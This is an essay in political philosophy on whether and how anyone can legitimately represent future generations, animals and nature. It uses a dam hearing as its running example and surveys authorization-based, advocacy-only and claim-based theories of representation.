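# Who may speak for future generations, animals and others who cannot speak for themselves

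## The problem of speaking for those who cannot answer

Political representation means speaking, deciding or acting in public life on behalf of others. In its most familiar form, voters choose a representative and can replace her at the next election. But people and organisations also claim to speak for those who have no vote, including future generations, animals, rivers, forests and, lately, AI systems. Philosophers and political theorists disagree about whether anyone can have a right to do this, and about what could give them that right. The problem is older than environmental politics, since Thomas Hobbes described in the seventeenth century how someone might represent a bridge.

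Suppose a government panel holds a hearing on a proposed dam. A councillor speaks for the valley, whose voters elected him, and a lawyer speaks for the construction company, whose directors hired him and can fire him. An officer of a river charity then says she speaks for the salmon, which the dam would cut off from the gravel beds where they spawn, and for the people who will live downstream in a hundred years. She is a self-appointed representative, someone who claims to speak for others who have neither elected nor appointed her. The salmon and the future residents cannot contradict her if she mistakes their interests or trades them away for something her charity wants more. They are a voiceless constituency, meaning that the decision affects them but they cannot choose, instruct, contradict or dismiss whoever speaks for them.

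She may be entirely sincere, and she may know more about the river than anyone else in the room. The difficulty would remain.

### What it is to represent someone

Most modern discussion starts from the political theorist Hanna Pitkin's *The Concept of Representation* (1967), which defined representing as making present again something that is absent. The councillor makes the valley present in the sense that its views and interests count at the hearing while its residents are at work. Pitkin thought that people use the word in several ways, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* sorts into four views. A representative may hold the position through a formal arrangement such as an election, resemble the represented, be a symbol of them, or act for them in substance. The charity's officer has no such formal position and does not resemble a salmon. She might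 become a symbol of the river, but she claims to act for the salmon and for the people of the next century, so Pitkin's account of acting for others is the relevant one.

That account makes two demands that are in tension. A representative must use her own judgment to promote the interest of the represented, and she must also be responsive to them. Pitkin therefore assumed that the person represented is "conceived as capable of action and judgment" and does not object to what the representative does in his name. He need not have given instructions; his wishes need only be, in her phrase, "potentially there and potentially relevant".

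Pitkin held that each side of an old dispute about representation was partly right. James Madison saw representatives as delegates, who carry out the wishes of those who sent them. Edmund Burke saw them as trustees, who act on their own judgment of the interests they have a duty to serve. A salmon does not have, and could never have, wishes about licensing decisions, so the officer can act for it only as a trustee. The people of the next century are an odder case, because they will have wishes about the dam, perhaps strong ones, but not until a hundred years after the hearing closes.

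Democracies usually judge whether a representative has a right to the role by authorization and accountability. Authorization is the act by which the represented give someone the right to act for them. Accountability is the power of the represented, or of someone on their behalf, to demand reasons and impose a penalty. An election supplies both, since the voters who chose the councillor can also remove him. The theorist Jane Mansbridge has pointed out that a representative can explain what he did without being penalized for it. The charity's officer can explain herself fully to her board or to the panel, but the salmon cannot understand the explanation or penalize her if it is bad.

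O'Neill (2001), in *Representing people, representing nature, representing the world*, argues that small citizens' panels often claim legitimacy because they include members of different groups, although those groups never authorized these members and cannot hold them to account. For O'Neill this is already a problem when the groups consist of living people. It is worse for nonhumans and future generations, for whom authorization, accountability and presence are necessarily missing, however well a hearing is run.

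Some philosophers have argued that the idea of representing an animal is incoherent, because an agent acts for a principal, and a principal must be able to hire, instruct and dismiss the agent. In *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, Feinberg (1974) grants that dogs and cats can do none of these things but rejects the conclusion. Some agents only pass on instructions, and nobody can do that for an animal. Others, including many trustees and lawyers, are experts with full discretion, and agents of this kind need almost nothing from the principal. Small children have trustees and attorneys to whom they never consented, and courts impose attorneys on defendants who do not want one or who never appeared for trial. Feinberg concedes that it may be unwise to let anyone represent a principal without the principal's knowledge or consent, in which case nobody should speak for an animal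 in a legally binding way, but he holds that this would not make the idea incoherent.

This seems right, and it shifts the problem from what the word means to who has a right to the role. Feinberg's human examples also depend heavily on their circumstances. A court that appoints a child's attorney can replace him, and the child may grow up and complain, but no court appointed the charity's officer.

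Hobbes had proposed that an outside authority could appoint the representative. As Brown reconstructs the argument in *Speaking for Nature*, a child or a bridge cannot authorize anyone, but whoever governs the child or owns the bridge can appoint someone to represent it "by fiction". Brown adapts the idea to democracies by putting citizens in the owner's place, so that they might, for example, authorize an environmental agency to speak for polar bears. He admits that this falls short of the ordinary democratic standard, because only the human audience can judge how well the agency does. The dam case raises a further problem, because the public that owns a river may want the electricity, whereas the owner of a bridge generally wants the bridge to stand.

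### Accepted, effective, legitimate

Suppose the officer impresses the panel's chairman. He lists her as the voice of the river, asks her what the salmon need, and records her answers in his report as the salmon's. She now has a standing at the hearing that she lacked when she walked in. The philosopher Wendy Salkin calls this audience conferral and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, insists that it is not a form of authorization. An audience can give someone the power to influence it without anyone granting her a right, even if she does not know she has that power or does not want it.

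Occupying the role of representative is different from having a right to it, which is what makes a representative legitimate. Theorists dispute how closely the two are related. In Andrew Rehfeld's theory, someone is a representative because the relevant audience recognizes them as one, and Michael Saward treats representation as a claim that audiences accept or reject. Neither view implies that whoever gains recognition deserves it. Brown gives the example of an undemocratic state's envoy whom the United Nations accepts as representing that state's citizens. The envoy occupies the role, though the citizens may have had no part in it. Brown would call him legitimate, but not democratically legitimate. The word "legitimate" is more useful if we keep it for the right to the role and say only that the United Nations accepts the envoy.

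It also matters who accepts a representative. When voters accept their councillor, that is some evidence of his right to speak for them, because they know their own affairs and could withdraw their acceptance. The chairman's acceptance of the charity's officer is evidence only of what the chairman thinks, and her donors' acceptance is evidence only that they like her work.

Effectiveness is different again, and it has two senses. The officer may persuade the panel to refuse the dam, and she may do the salmon some good. The first does not guarantee the second, because the refusal might lead to a worse scheme upstream. A speaker can succeed or fail in both senses, whether she is a councillor with a perfect mandate or a lobbyist whom nobody appointed. Good results are a reason to be glad that someone spoke, but theories of representation differ sharply on whether they also give that person a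 right to speak next time.

### Why the absent seem to need a spokesperson

The most common argument for letting the officer speak at all rests on the affected-interests principle, which holds that those whose interests a decision affects should have some influence over it. An early form of the idea appears in the Roman law maxim that what touches everyone needs everyone's approval. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, attributes the principle's appeal to a basic intuition about what democracy is good for. People want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, and without one they are likely to live under forces they barely control.

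The principle does not mention citizenship, which is why it so often serves as a premise in arguments for global democracy, as the abstract of *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* notes. If the dam would dry up farms across a border, the farmers there have as good a claim to influence the decision as the valley's voters. The same reasoning extends easily to people in the future. The dam will stand for a century or more, and the people living below it then will have to deal with the silt and altered floods and pay to take it down.

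These people cannot take part, however, and so the argument needs another step: somebody must take part for them. That step is less secure than it looks. On a weak reading of the principle, the panel owes the absent only fair consideration of their interests, which it could give by reading a good hydrological survey. On a strong reading it owes them a share in the decision, and then someone has to hold that share. Even on the strong reading the principle does not pick out the holder. The charity's officer, the state's engineers and the construction company could all say, with some plausibility, that they have the future valley at heart. (The company will point to a hundred years of cheap power.)

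Writers also disagree about whether the all-affected principle covers distant generations. Rose (2016), in *Constitutions, Democratic Self-Determination and the Institutional Empowerment of Future Generations*, argues that it does, because the living will always affect those who come later. He thinks this makes full self-determination for future generations impossible, and even the demand for it self-contradictory. The living can still adopt an attitude he calls "reflective paternalism" and create institutions that bring future interests into present decisions. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, argues that nobody can affect people who will live several generations from now, so a democracy that fails to involve them does not violate the principle.

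Tännsjö's claim sounds wild, but a well-known argument leads to something like it. A large project changes who moves where and who has children with whom. After a century, the people living below the dam may be people who would never have existed without it, so it is hard to say that the dam made them worse off. If this argument is right, "affect" is the wrong word for what the living do to the distant future. It would not follow that the panel may ignore the valley's later inhabitants, whoever they turn out to be, since they can still have good or bad lives there. But the case for a spokesperson would have to rest on something other than the affected-interests principle.

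The salmon raise a different doubt. Living salmon are plainly affected, but the intuition Warren describes is about wanting a say, and a salmon does not want one. For animals, then, the principle has to rest only on their having interests at stake, without the support it draws from the value of people governing themselves.

### Who cannot answer, and why

Future people are absent only because they have not been born yet. They will be able to reason, vote, feel resentment and read the transcript of the hearing. They will also disagree with one another, as the valley's present inhabitants do, so any claim to state a single view of the dam on their behalf is suspect. They will be able to judge the officer after her death, but not to correct or punish her. When Feinberg argued that it makes sense to speak of their rights, he openly assumed that human beings very much like us would still exist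 in five hundred years. Most claims made on behalf of future people need some similar assumption.

Sentient animals are the reverse case. They exist now, and they have what Feinberg called appetites, urges and rudimentary purposes, whose satisfaction makes up their good. If salmon are sentient, a person can learn something by watching what they seek and avoid. But they cannot take part in political argument. Brown notes that most animals cannot critically assess a claim that somebody makes on their behalf, and so cannot accept or reject it. The panel can treat a salmon turning back from warm water as evidence about the water, but not about the salmon's confidence in the charity.

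Rivers and species may have no point of view. Feinberg thought that "mere things", even a beautiful wilderness or the Taj Mahal, have no interests of their own because they have no wishes, drives or aims from which an interest could arise. Custodians maintain the Taj Mahal for the sake of people who care about it. The officer should therefore tell the panel whether "the salmon" means the population or the individual fish. A hatchery might save the population but make the individual fish miserable, and the individual fish are more likely to have a good of their own.

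Burke's politics, as Pitkin describes it, offers a way around Feinberg's objection. Burke believed that some interests belong to nobody in particular. He saw the agricultural interest, for example, as an objective reality distinct from the interests of farmers. Birmingham elected no members of Parliament, but in his view it had "virtual" representation there because Bristol elected some and both cities shared in the trading interest. On this model, someone might represent the health of a river even though the river has no point of view. But no holder of that interest exists to say that the representative has got it wrong, whereas Birmingham's inhabitants could at least complain about the arrangement.

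Living adults whom the procedure shuts out are in a different position, because they can reply to whoever speaks for them. If only landowners were notified of the dam hearing, someone who spoke uninvited for the tenants on the flood plain might well misrepresent them. Critics of aid charities have long made that complaint by asking "Who elected Oxfam?" But the tenants could turn up, disown her and send somebody else, and the obvious remedy is to let them in. Brown observes that writers on the representation of nature often compare the inclusion of nonhumans with that of women and ethnic minorities. The comparison may be fair as a plea for moral concern, but it misleads as a guide to legitimacy, because those groups could speak for themselves as soon as others stopped preventing them. A test of legitimacy that depends on such a reply will not work for the salmon. Small children fall somewhere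 between, since many of them will one day be able to answer.

In ordinary politics, consent gives a representative the right to act and shows that the people with most at stake thought her fit for the task. The prospect of dismissal keeps her attentive, and dismissal removes her when she fails. Neither the salmon nor the people of the next century can consent to a spokesperson or dismiss her. A substitute for consent and dismissal might serve some of these purposes but not others. For example, a court could appoint the charity's officer without knowing anything about fish, and a rival biologist could expose her errors without having any power to remove her. The positions on who may speak for the voiceless divide over whether any such substitute is good enough.

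## The strict view that without authorization there is only advocacy

Some theorists think nothing can substitute for authorization. On their view the charity's officer may argue for the interests of the salmon and of the people of the next century, but only as an advocate. She cannot represent them, because nobody gave her the right to act in their name, and an advocate doesn't claim that right. *Representing the Future* (Campos 2020) defends this position in detail for future people and extends it to animals. Ben Saunders, whom Cruz (2018) quotes and disagrees with in *The Case for Democratic Patients*, draws a similar line. He writes that ruling in people's interests is guardianship, and that democracy differs from it by respecting people as agents whose expressed wishes count.

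The philosopher Anja Karnein supplies some of the objections in "Can We Represent Future Generations?" (2016) but does not accept the strict view. According to Rutsche's (2017) review of *Institutions for Future Generations*, Karnein concludes that we can represent them. Her model is a modified form of surrogate representation. Zwarthoed (2018) explains in *Political Representation of Future Generations* that under this model a speaker must show, by her personal characteristics or the positions she defends, that she is suited to represent a particular group.

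### Nobody to authorize, nobody to object

The short argument is that representation requires authorization and accountability, and since the unborn cannot authorize representatives or hold them to account in time, nobody can represent them. Campos knows that this will not persuade theorists who reject the first premise. Several of them would count a claim as representative if it fits the interests that the people represented turn out to have, even if nobody can confirm the fit for a hundred years.

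Campos replies that a speaker does not become somebody's representative just because her words fit that person's interests well. Before an election, the valley contains thousands of people with opinions about the river. When they elect a councillor, they become a constituency that can make demands of him, and he takes on duties towards them. Campos thinks that representation always creates such a relationship, and that in ordinary politics it comes about through consent or repudiation. Neither happens between the officer and the people of the next century. She announces that they are a constituency, describes what it wants and declares herself bound to serve it. She has invented this constituency, and it can never hold her to her promise. Campos argues that if this were enough, a speaker could bring anything at all into politics in the same way.

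A government might try to fix the defect by appointing her. Campos considers Rose's proposal that the present political system authorize proxies and oblige them to serve future people. He answers that the proxies would represent the system that appointed them and its present interest in hearing about the future. He also does not think it would help to choose someone who resembles the people of the next century, such as a teenager from the valley. A school council can mirror a school's teachers, pupils and parents without representing the school.

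The salmon do exist, so Campos excludes them on other grounds. He says that only existing humans with politically relevant interests can be represented. The relationship must also give them rights against their representative and duties under the laws she helps to make, and salmon cannot have a duty to obey a licensing decision. Campos lists being human as a separate condition, but he thinks it follows from the others, since animals cannot hold rights and duties within the relationship.

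### Uncertain interests and convenient ones

Even an authorized spokesperson would have to say what the people of the next century need, and nobody at the hearing knows whether they will still farm the valley or how much rain will fall on it. Zwarthoed replies that some needs are safe to assume, such as fresh air, clean water and adequate food. That is true, but these needs don't decide the case because both sides can appeal to them. A reservoir stores drinking water for dry summers, and a free-running river keeps the fish alive.

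It is also unclear which future people she would be speaking for. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, points out that "future generations" refers to different people for different policies, because the effects of an energy policy and of a social security reform last for different lengths of time. People who live while the dam's turbines run will get cheap power, and those who live afterwards will have to pay to take the dam down, so anyone who claims to speak for all of them has to favour some over others. The officer also has to manage a conflict between future people and the salmon, since she speaks for both. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Representing future generations in the political process* warns that future people may not adequately consider the interests of animals, and the valley's later inhabitants may well prefer irrigation to fish.

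These problems also arise with people who can speak for themselves. The councillor's voters disagree about the dam, and some have no idea what they will need in twenty years. But voters who lose out can say so and vote against him. Uncertainty and conflict therefore count against the officer mainly because those she misdescribes cannot correct her.

Karnein's worry starts from the same fact. As the political philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy reports it in *Democracy and Future Generations*, on the Blog of the APA, speakers may find it convenient to further their own agenda by speaking for future people, who cannot contradict them. Setälä notes that someone may invoke future generations for a goal that everybody accepts, such as a living environment, for a disputable one, such as preserving certain cultural values, or for an immoral one, such as restoring an empire. The worry can apply to the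 officer even if she is honest, because her charity depends on donors, who may much prefer salmon to eels.

Setälä does not conclude that everyone should stop making such claims. She thinks people living now can expose the most distorted ones, and that future generations should have representation in some sense weaker than the electoral one. Zwarthoed suggests choosing the speaker with great care, as people choose judges and nannies, so that less depends on the threat of dismissal. Hungary, for example, requires its ombudsman for future generations to have a law degree and a strong academic record on the environment, and to hold no other job. Such vetting is sensible but limited, because a government that vets a spokesperson for the future is choosing someone to criticize its own decisions, whereas parents who vet a nanny want what is good for the child.

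### A constituency that depends on the decision

The remaining argument comes from the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. The problem is that large projects change who will be born, and it is behind Tännsjö's doubts about distant generations. It also casts doubt on the officer's most natural claim about the dam, that the people who live here in a hundred years would be better off without it.

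Suppose the panel approves the dam. An electrician moves to the valley to work on it and marries a local teacher. A century later their great-granddaughter, Mara, lives downstream beside a silted river and pays a levy towards the dam's removal, but her life is still decent. If the panel refuses, the electrician never comes and the teacher marries someone else. A century later a man named Tomas lives in what would have been Mara's street, beside a clear river, and Mara has never existed. Something similar happens to other families, because the dam's jobs, power prices and flooded roads change who meets whom, and when. After a few generations the two possible populations may have almost no one in common.

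The officer's sentence is true of a particular person only if that person lives in both futures and does worse in the one with the dam. Mara lives only in the future with the dam. Refusing it would not have given her a cleaner river, and as long as her life is worth living she cannot complain that the panel left her worse off. Tomas lives only in the future without the dam, so he has no complaint either. If the officer means to speak for Mara and her neighbours, she is arguing for a decision under which they will never be born, and if she means Tomas and his neighbours, they will exist only if the panel refuses the dam.

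Zwarthoed considers a similar choice between depleting and conserving resources, and notes the bizarre result that representatives of future people speak for their constituents' interests whichever way they vote. The construction company's lawyer could therefore claim to represent the valley's future on the same basis as the officer. The councillor's position differs because his present voters are the same people whether he supports or opposes the dam.

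The puzzle also makes it hard for future people to settle the matter by approving or rejecting the speaker afterwards. If the panel builds the dam, only Mara's population will be there to ask, and they may be glad that the officer lost. Hypothetical acceptance, the test of whether the represented could reasonably be expected to accept this speaker if they were able to judge, has the same problem unless someone first specifies which population must accept the speaker.

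But a child who is two years old on the day of the hearing will exist whether or not the dam is built, so the dam can make her worse off. Cruz recalls Feinberg's case of a man who hides a bomb in a kindergarten with a timer set for six years. The bomb kills five-year-olds who had not been born when he hid it, yet it would be absurd to say that nobody could have objected on their behalf. The case is clear because hiding the bomb did not affect who would be in the classroom. So the non-identity problem arises only when a decision helps determine who will exist, and even then it has no force if the resulting lives are not worth living.

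González-Ricoy describes another solution, which assigns rights to future persons as a type, meaning human beings in general, whoever they turn out to be. He thinks most philosophers believe some solution works. The officer could use this one by saying that whoever lives downstream will need drinkable water. That claim survives the objection, and it resembles what the councillor does when he speaks for a valley whose residents come and go. But she would no longer be saying what particular people would want from the panel, only what any human being needs from a river, which a hydrologist could have told the panel.

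### Consideration, advocacy and children

Most strict theorists still want decision-makers themselves to consider the future. Jensen's *Future generations in democracy* (2015) favors considering the interests of future generations within existing democracy over giving them genuine representation. It argues that representation violates political equality, risks distorting deliberation and undermines autonomy, and that what matters for democracy is impartial deliberation that takes sufficient account of the interests of all affected parties.

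The loss of equality is easiest to see in a legislature. Unborn people over many generations vastly outnumber the living, so if each counted as much as a living person, their spokespeople would hold a permanent majority. Zwarthoed describes a proposal by Kristian Skagen Ekeli that avoids this by reserving about 5% of seats for representatives of the unborn. Campos objects that the idea of representation includes involving the represented as equals, which 5% of the seats would not do. The idea of representation also doesn't explain why the figure should be 5% rather than 2% or 40%.

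To consider future people at the dam hearing, the panel would commission forecasts of silt, floods and the cost of removal, weigh them, and give reasons that others can criticize. Someone must still decide how far the duty extends. Cruz sets out three versions of the affected-interests principle, which he takes from the political theorist Robert Goodin. The panel could work with the version that covers everyone whom its decision will probably affect, though that is still a large group. It cannot consult everyone whom the decision actually affects, because who is affected depends on what it decides. Nor can it consult everyone whom the decision might possibly affect, because that would include people in every conceivable future.

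According to Zwarthoed, Jensen also poses a dilemma called the Münchhausen problem, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. If the living do not care enough about future people, they cannot be trusted to choose or serve as representatives for them. If they do care enough, future people do not need special representatives. Zwarthoed replies that people's concern can change, and that hearing someone argue for the future may lead citizens and lawmakers to see an issue differently. The dilemma also counts against Jensen's remedy, because a panel that cares nothing for the next century is unlikely to consider it conscientiously.

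The charity can still advocate under its own name. Campos distinguishes representing from lobbying, which can give a voice to any interest, and companies already have lobbyists in this sense. The officer would tell the panel that she appears for a charity whose members want the salmon run to survive, and she would present her biologists' findings. The panel could check all of this, and the members could dismiss her if she misstated their views.

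Campos's positive proposal concerns children, who he argues are already among the represented although they have no vote. His reasons are that the law protects and governs them, and that they hold rights from birth that others exercise until they can do so themselves. Parents do this in private life, and elected officials can do it in public life. He does not want parents to cast votes on their children's behalf, since they would tend to vote twice for their own interests.

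A child's present interests also extend over the rest of her life. Suppose a girl is born in the valley during the week of the hearing. She already has an interest in reaching adulthood in good health and with the means to use her rights as a citizen. A boy born next door just before her eighteenth birthday will have the same interests when he is born. If the council properly looks after the girl's long-term interests, it protects much of what the boy will need, without anyone claiming to represent him before he exists. Once he is born, the council represents him directly, and his interests extend further into the future than hers.

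This method is ingenious and requires no new institution, but it does nothing for the salmon and works best for harms that build up steadily. A dam might instead provide cheap power for ninety years and then leave the valley with a silted-up reservoir, in which case the girl and every other child alive at the hearing could be better off. Campos concedes that his method falls short of representing future persons and claims only that it might help to justify policies that protect people very far in the future.

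### Infants, patients and a change of name

Campos's argument about children also creates a problem for the strict view. The newborn girl never authorized the councillor, yet Campos agrees that he represents her. Authorization by each person represented therefore cannot be what separates representation from advocacy. A strict theorist might say that the girl's neighbours authorized the councillor under rules that she will be able to use at eighteen. This reply covers the girl but not an adult with a severe cognitive disability who will never be able to use those rules, and hardly anyone would say the councillor merely lobbies for that adult.

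Campos relies on the fact that the infant and the disabled adult exist, are human and have legal standing. This supports his view on future people, who do not exist yet. But it weakens his reply to Rose, because when a court appoints an attorney for a baby, nobody concludes that the attorney represents the court. The criteria help him less with animals. He excludes animals because they cannot hold rights and duties within the relationship, but he also writes that infants are "utterly incapable of being under an obligation". Most infants grow out of this, but the disabled adult may not. Excluding the salmon then rests on their not being human, a moral premise that someone who cares about salmon has no reason to accept.

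Cruz asks what democracy owes to those who are incapable of democratic agency but have interests that democratic decisions affect. He calls them democratic patients. Depending on one's theory of interests, they may include young children, future humans, sentient animals and even plants. His argument builds on the philosopher David Estlund's observation that tossing a coin would be a perfectly fair way to make political decisions. Nobody wants to license dams that way, so people must value democracy partly because its procedures aim at good decisions. Juries are legitimate for a similar reason, although they sometimes get the verdict wrong, and they have to consider all the relevant evidence fairly. Cruz concludes that the interests of democratic patients are relevant evidence. The panel therefore has to consider the salmon's interests fairly, but it may still approve the dam.

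Jensen could accept nearly all of this. A jury hears evidence about a murder victim without anyone casting a vote in the victim's name. He and Cruz disagree about who should consider the interests of those who cannot speak for themselves. Cruz doubts that voters and officials can do it by imagining those interests on their own, because people are biased towards themselves and those they feel close to. He points out that changing men's attitudes to women was good, but that durable institutions such as women's suffrage secured the gains. He therefore wants institutions that identify democratic patients and their interests, find policies that suit them, and have some influence on the outcome. Such an institution would seem to need somebody to act as a spokesperson, and Cruz accepts this when he says that patients can have an indirect voice through proxies. Suffrage is an imperfect analogy, though,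 since women cast their own votes.

Calling the officer an advocate limits her influence in one way, because only a representative can settle a dispute. This partly answers the more practical objection that the label leaves her influence unchanged. Suppose she agrees to drop her opposition if the company builds a fish ladder, a stepped channel that lets salmon swim past a dam. If she represents the salmon, the panel may treat their side of the dispute as closed. If she is an advocate, the panel knows only that a charity is satisfied, and must still ask a biologist whether the fish will use the ladder.

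But the chairman in the example had been recording her answers as the salmon's own, and he may keep doing so whatever the programme calls her. Strict theorists can tell him to consider the salmon's interests for himself, but they have much less to say about what she owes the salmon while he still relies on her answers.

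## Representation as a claim that an audience accepts

Strict theorists have trouble with the chairman who writes down the officer's answers as the salmon's own. Other theorists start with people like him. They postpone the question of who authorized the officer and ask what happens when someone claims to speak for a group and someone else believes her. The political theorists Michael Saward and Andrew Rehfeld each published an account of this kind in 2006. On both accounts, representation depends on how people receive a would-be representative, so unelected spokespeople can qualify. Saward and Rehfeld disagree about whose reception counts, and this matters much more when the represented are fish than when they are voters.

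### A claim in five parts

Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, objects that theorists such as Pitkin take the represented for granted. They assume that a constituency already has interests, which a good representative finds out and serves. Saward thinks a constituency's interests are never simply there to be found. The valley contains farmers, commuters and pensioners who want different things, so when the councillor says that the valley needs jobs, he is choosing some facts about it and leaving out others. Saward (2006), in *Representation*, applies the idea to environmental politics and says that a representative has to read interests into a constituency.

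In his five-part formula, a maker puts forward a subject, which stands for an object related to a referent, and offers the result to an audience.

At the hearing, the officer is the maker, because she makes the claim, and also the subject, because she offers herself as the one who stands for the salmon. The maker and subject would be different if the charity's press office presented her, or a photograph of a leaping fish, as the voice of the river. The referent is the actual fish in the river. The object is her portrayal of them, for example as a wild run that must reach the upper gravel beds and has no use for a hatchery. The audience is the panel.

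The most important distinction here is between the referent, the salmon themselves, and the object, a claimant's picture of them. Saward compares the object to a Rembrandt self-portrait, which is not Rembrandt. The construction company's lawyer can offer a different object for the same fish, a stock that a hatchery could keep at its present size for a century. Saward accepts that the referent limits what people can plausibly say about it, and that a strong consensus among scientists is a strong sign that a description is valid. If every fish biologist says that hatchery salmon in such rivers die out within a few generations, the lawyer's picture is hard to defend. But biologists could agree on all the facts and still leave open whether "the salmon" at the hearing should mean a number of fish or a way of life.

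The people of the next century fit the formula less easily because they do not exist on the day of the hearing. Saward describes the referent as the "sheer materiality of people and things", and Mara, the great-granddaughter who will be born only if the dam goes ahead, has no materiality yet. Thomas Fossen's *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* suggests a looser definition, in which the referent is whatever a claim purports to be about. Literary critics can disagree about Sancho Panza, who never had a body, provided they are talking about the same Sancho. The officer can therefore make claims about people who do not exist yet. But under Fossen's proviso, if she means the population that will live beside a free river and the lawyer means the one that will live below the dam, they are describing different people and have not contradicted each other. Their claims conflict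 only if both mean whoever turns out to live there.

Saward also notices that some claims hardly look like claims. The councillor seldom has to say that he represents the valley, because he was elected, whereas the officer has to announce that she speaks for the salmon and then defend it. Saward hypothesizes that people make their claims most explicitly when the claims are new or controversial. The panel will probably question her claim harder than his, even if his account of what the valley wants is the less accurate one.

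A claim-maker also has to draw on what the audience already believes. Saward calls these existing beliefs "ready mades", and they include familiar lines such as "I am one of you" or "she's an expert". Someone who speaks for salmon has many to use, since people already admire the fish for swimming home against the current. An audience would not take seriously someone who spoke for the river's leeches, however much the leeches had at stake.

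### Reading back and silencing

Other people can dispute any picture a claim-maker offers. Saward calls this "reading back" and gives the example of a constituent who says "who are you to tell me what I want?" In the 2005 British general election, the Conservative leader, Michael Howard, portrayed the public as deeply worried about immigration. Saward judges that the vote did not bear this out, because much of the audience did not accept the portrayal.

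According to Fossen, people can answer a claim about their group in two ways. They can say "I'm not one of you", which denies that the claim is about them, or "that's not who we are", which accepts that it is about them but rejects the description. If someone speaks for the tenants on the flood plain without asking them, one of the people they claim to speak for might say that she owns her house and is not a tenant, or that she is a tenant and would welcome the company's compensation.

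Reading back matters to Saward because he also sees that claims can silence people. By speaking for the tenants, a spokesman may give the panel a reason not to invite them. He may take over their voice even while saying that they have one, and he is more likely to succeed if he has money, a press office and a friend on the panel. Saward quotes the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who wrote of a "usurpatory ventriloquism" in speaking for others. But Saward also thinks that being named can help a group. Before anyone spoke of "the flood-plain tenants", they may have been forty households who barely knew one another. Once somebody claims to represent them, they have a name under which to object.

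The salmon cannot use the name, and the people of the next century will be able to say "that's not who we are" only after the dam has stood, or the river has run free, for a hundred years. Saward says that observers can also dispute a claim, so a rival biologist can tell the panel that the officer is wrong about the fish. This is a real and common check, but it differs from a constituent's reply because the officer can ask the biologist for evidence, whereas a spokesman cannot very well ask a tenant how she knows that he has misdescribed what she wants.

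Silencing also works differently here, because the officer might silence other people who could speak for the salmon, rather than the salmon themselves, which could not have spoken at the hearing. For example, the panel might decide not to call an angler who has watched the spawning beds for thirty years, because the salmon already have a representative.

### When acceptance makes a claim legitimate

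In his 2006 article "The Representative Claim", Saward wants first to describe what people are doing when they make such claims, so he sets aside questions of right and wrong and says that a representative claim is "neither good nor bad" in principle. His 2010 book of the same title takes up legitimacy. Roughly, a claim is legitimate when the appropriate constituency accepts it under reasonable conditions of judgment. That constituency has to include the people the claim is about, and conditions are presumably not reasonable if those people hear only one claimant or will lose their homes for saying no.

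The test works well for the tenants. Their uninvited spokesman might be legitimate without an election if the households hear him, hear the alternatives and go along with him. But even here the test has a weakness. As Fossen reports, the theorist Lisa Disch and others have pointed out that representatives help to shape what their constituents want, so the constituents' approval is not an independent measure of how well their representatives have done. If a spokesman spends a year telling tenants that compensation is the only realistic hope, they may come to agree with him.

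Nobody can carry out the test for the salmon. In his 2006 chapter, Saward proposes open competition between portrayals of nature. He borrows John Stuart Mill's argument that we learn whether an opinion is right by setting it against others. His example is the Franklin River, which the government of Tasmania wanted to dam in the early 1980s. The state's former premier described the river as a "brown, leech-ridden ditch". Saward thinks it fortunate that Tasmania already had a strong environmental movement, which could offer the public a picture of a wild river instead. The dam was never built, though the federal government and the High Court had at least as much to do with that as the movement's portrayal did.

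To keep such contests going, Saward suggests placing several bodies alongside an elected parliament, including citizens' juries, local forums and an assembly of proxies for nature and future generations. He would add the precautionary principle, which calls for care where serious harm is possible but unproven, to cover interests that nobody yet understands. These are sensible ways to bring more descriptions of the river into the debate, and they test whether a portrayal holds up when people argue about it. But Saward's test of legitimacy is acceptance by the constituency, and these measures can't establish whether the salmon's side would have accepted the person who offered the portrayal.

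Saward also criticizes green theorists who hope to represent nature without portraying it. The political theorist Robert Goodin wants people to take nature's interests into their own thinking, and John Dryzek wants them to listen to signals from the natural world. Saward replies that both treat the listener as a passive receiver. Somebody has to decide that a warm, shallow pool is a signal about the salmon rather than about the herons, which may benefit from it.

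### Rehfeld's audience and its rules

Rehfeld begins *Towards a General Theory of Political Representation* with the envoy of an undemocratic state, whom other governments accept as its representative. If representation required authorization and accountability, the envoy would not be a representative, and it would be hard to explain why anybody signs treaties with him. Rehfeld proposes that a person is a representative when the relevant audience recognizes her as one according to its own rules.

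The relevant audience depends on the function, meaning the purpose for which somebody needs a representative. The rules of recognition have three parts: a qualified set, the people from whom the representative must come; a decision rule for picking someone out of that set; and a selection agent, the person or group who applies the rule.

Rehfeld illustrates the theory with a children's allowance. In one version of the case, a mother pays her three children every Saturday and is tired of paying them one by one, so she tells them to send somebody. The function is to collect the money for all three. The audience is the mother, because she will hand over the money only if she accepts one child as standing in for the others. The qualified set is the three children. They draw straws, which is the decision rule, and because they do the drawing themselves, they are also the selection agent. Ana draws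 the short straw and collects all three allowances.

She has represented Ben and Cleo, but only for this function and before this audience. She cannot agree to a smaller allowance on their behalf, and their teacher has no reason to treat her as speaking for them. If the boy next door turns up instead and the mother pays him by mistake, he is presumably an impostor, because her rules did not pick him.

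Ana would still be a representative if several details changed. The mother could choose the child herself, which would make her both audience and selection agent. Cleo could be asleep throughout and know nothing about it. The mother could even announce that she will pay whichever child reaches the kitchen first and says that she has come for everybody. The decision rule would then be self-declaration, and Ana would represent her brother and sister because she said so and her mother had decided that saying so was enough. If Ana is the eldest, always gets there first and always keeps a little of the money for herself, the rule is a bad one and the mother ought to change it. But on Rehfeld's theory, Ana was still the children's representative on all those Saturdays. Whether she was a legitimate one depends on whether her mother should have used that rule.

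Audiences usually judge claims to represent others by rules they already hold. Lawrence (2022), in *Justifying Representation of Future Generations and Nature*, recalls an example from Karnein, who speaks of a shared background norm. Members of the World Trade Organization might accept the person in charge of a country's military as its representative, but not the manager of a local convenience store, even one who knew trade policy thoroughly.

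In the dam case, the function is to put the salmon's side to the hearing, and the audience is the panel. Suppose the panel's rules allow any registered charity with a record of work on the river to speak for the fish if it files a form by the first of March. The qualified set is the charities with that record, the decision rule is to file the form, and each charity acts as its own selection agent. The officer files in February. On Rehfeld's theory she is now the salmon's representative before this panel, although the salmon had no part in selecting her. She would not be their representative before a court whose rules let no one speak for a fish, or before a newspaper that prefers to quote the angler.

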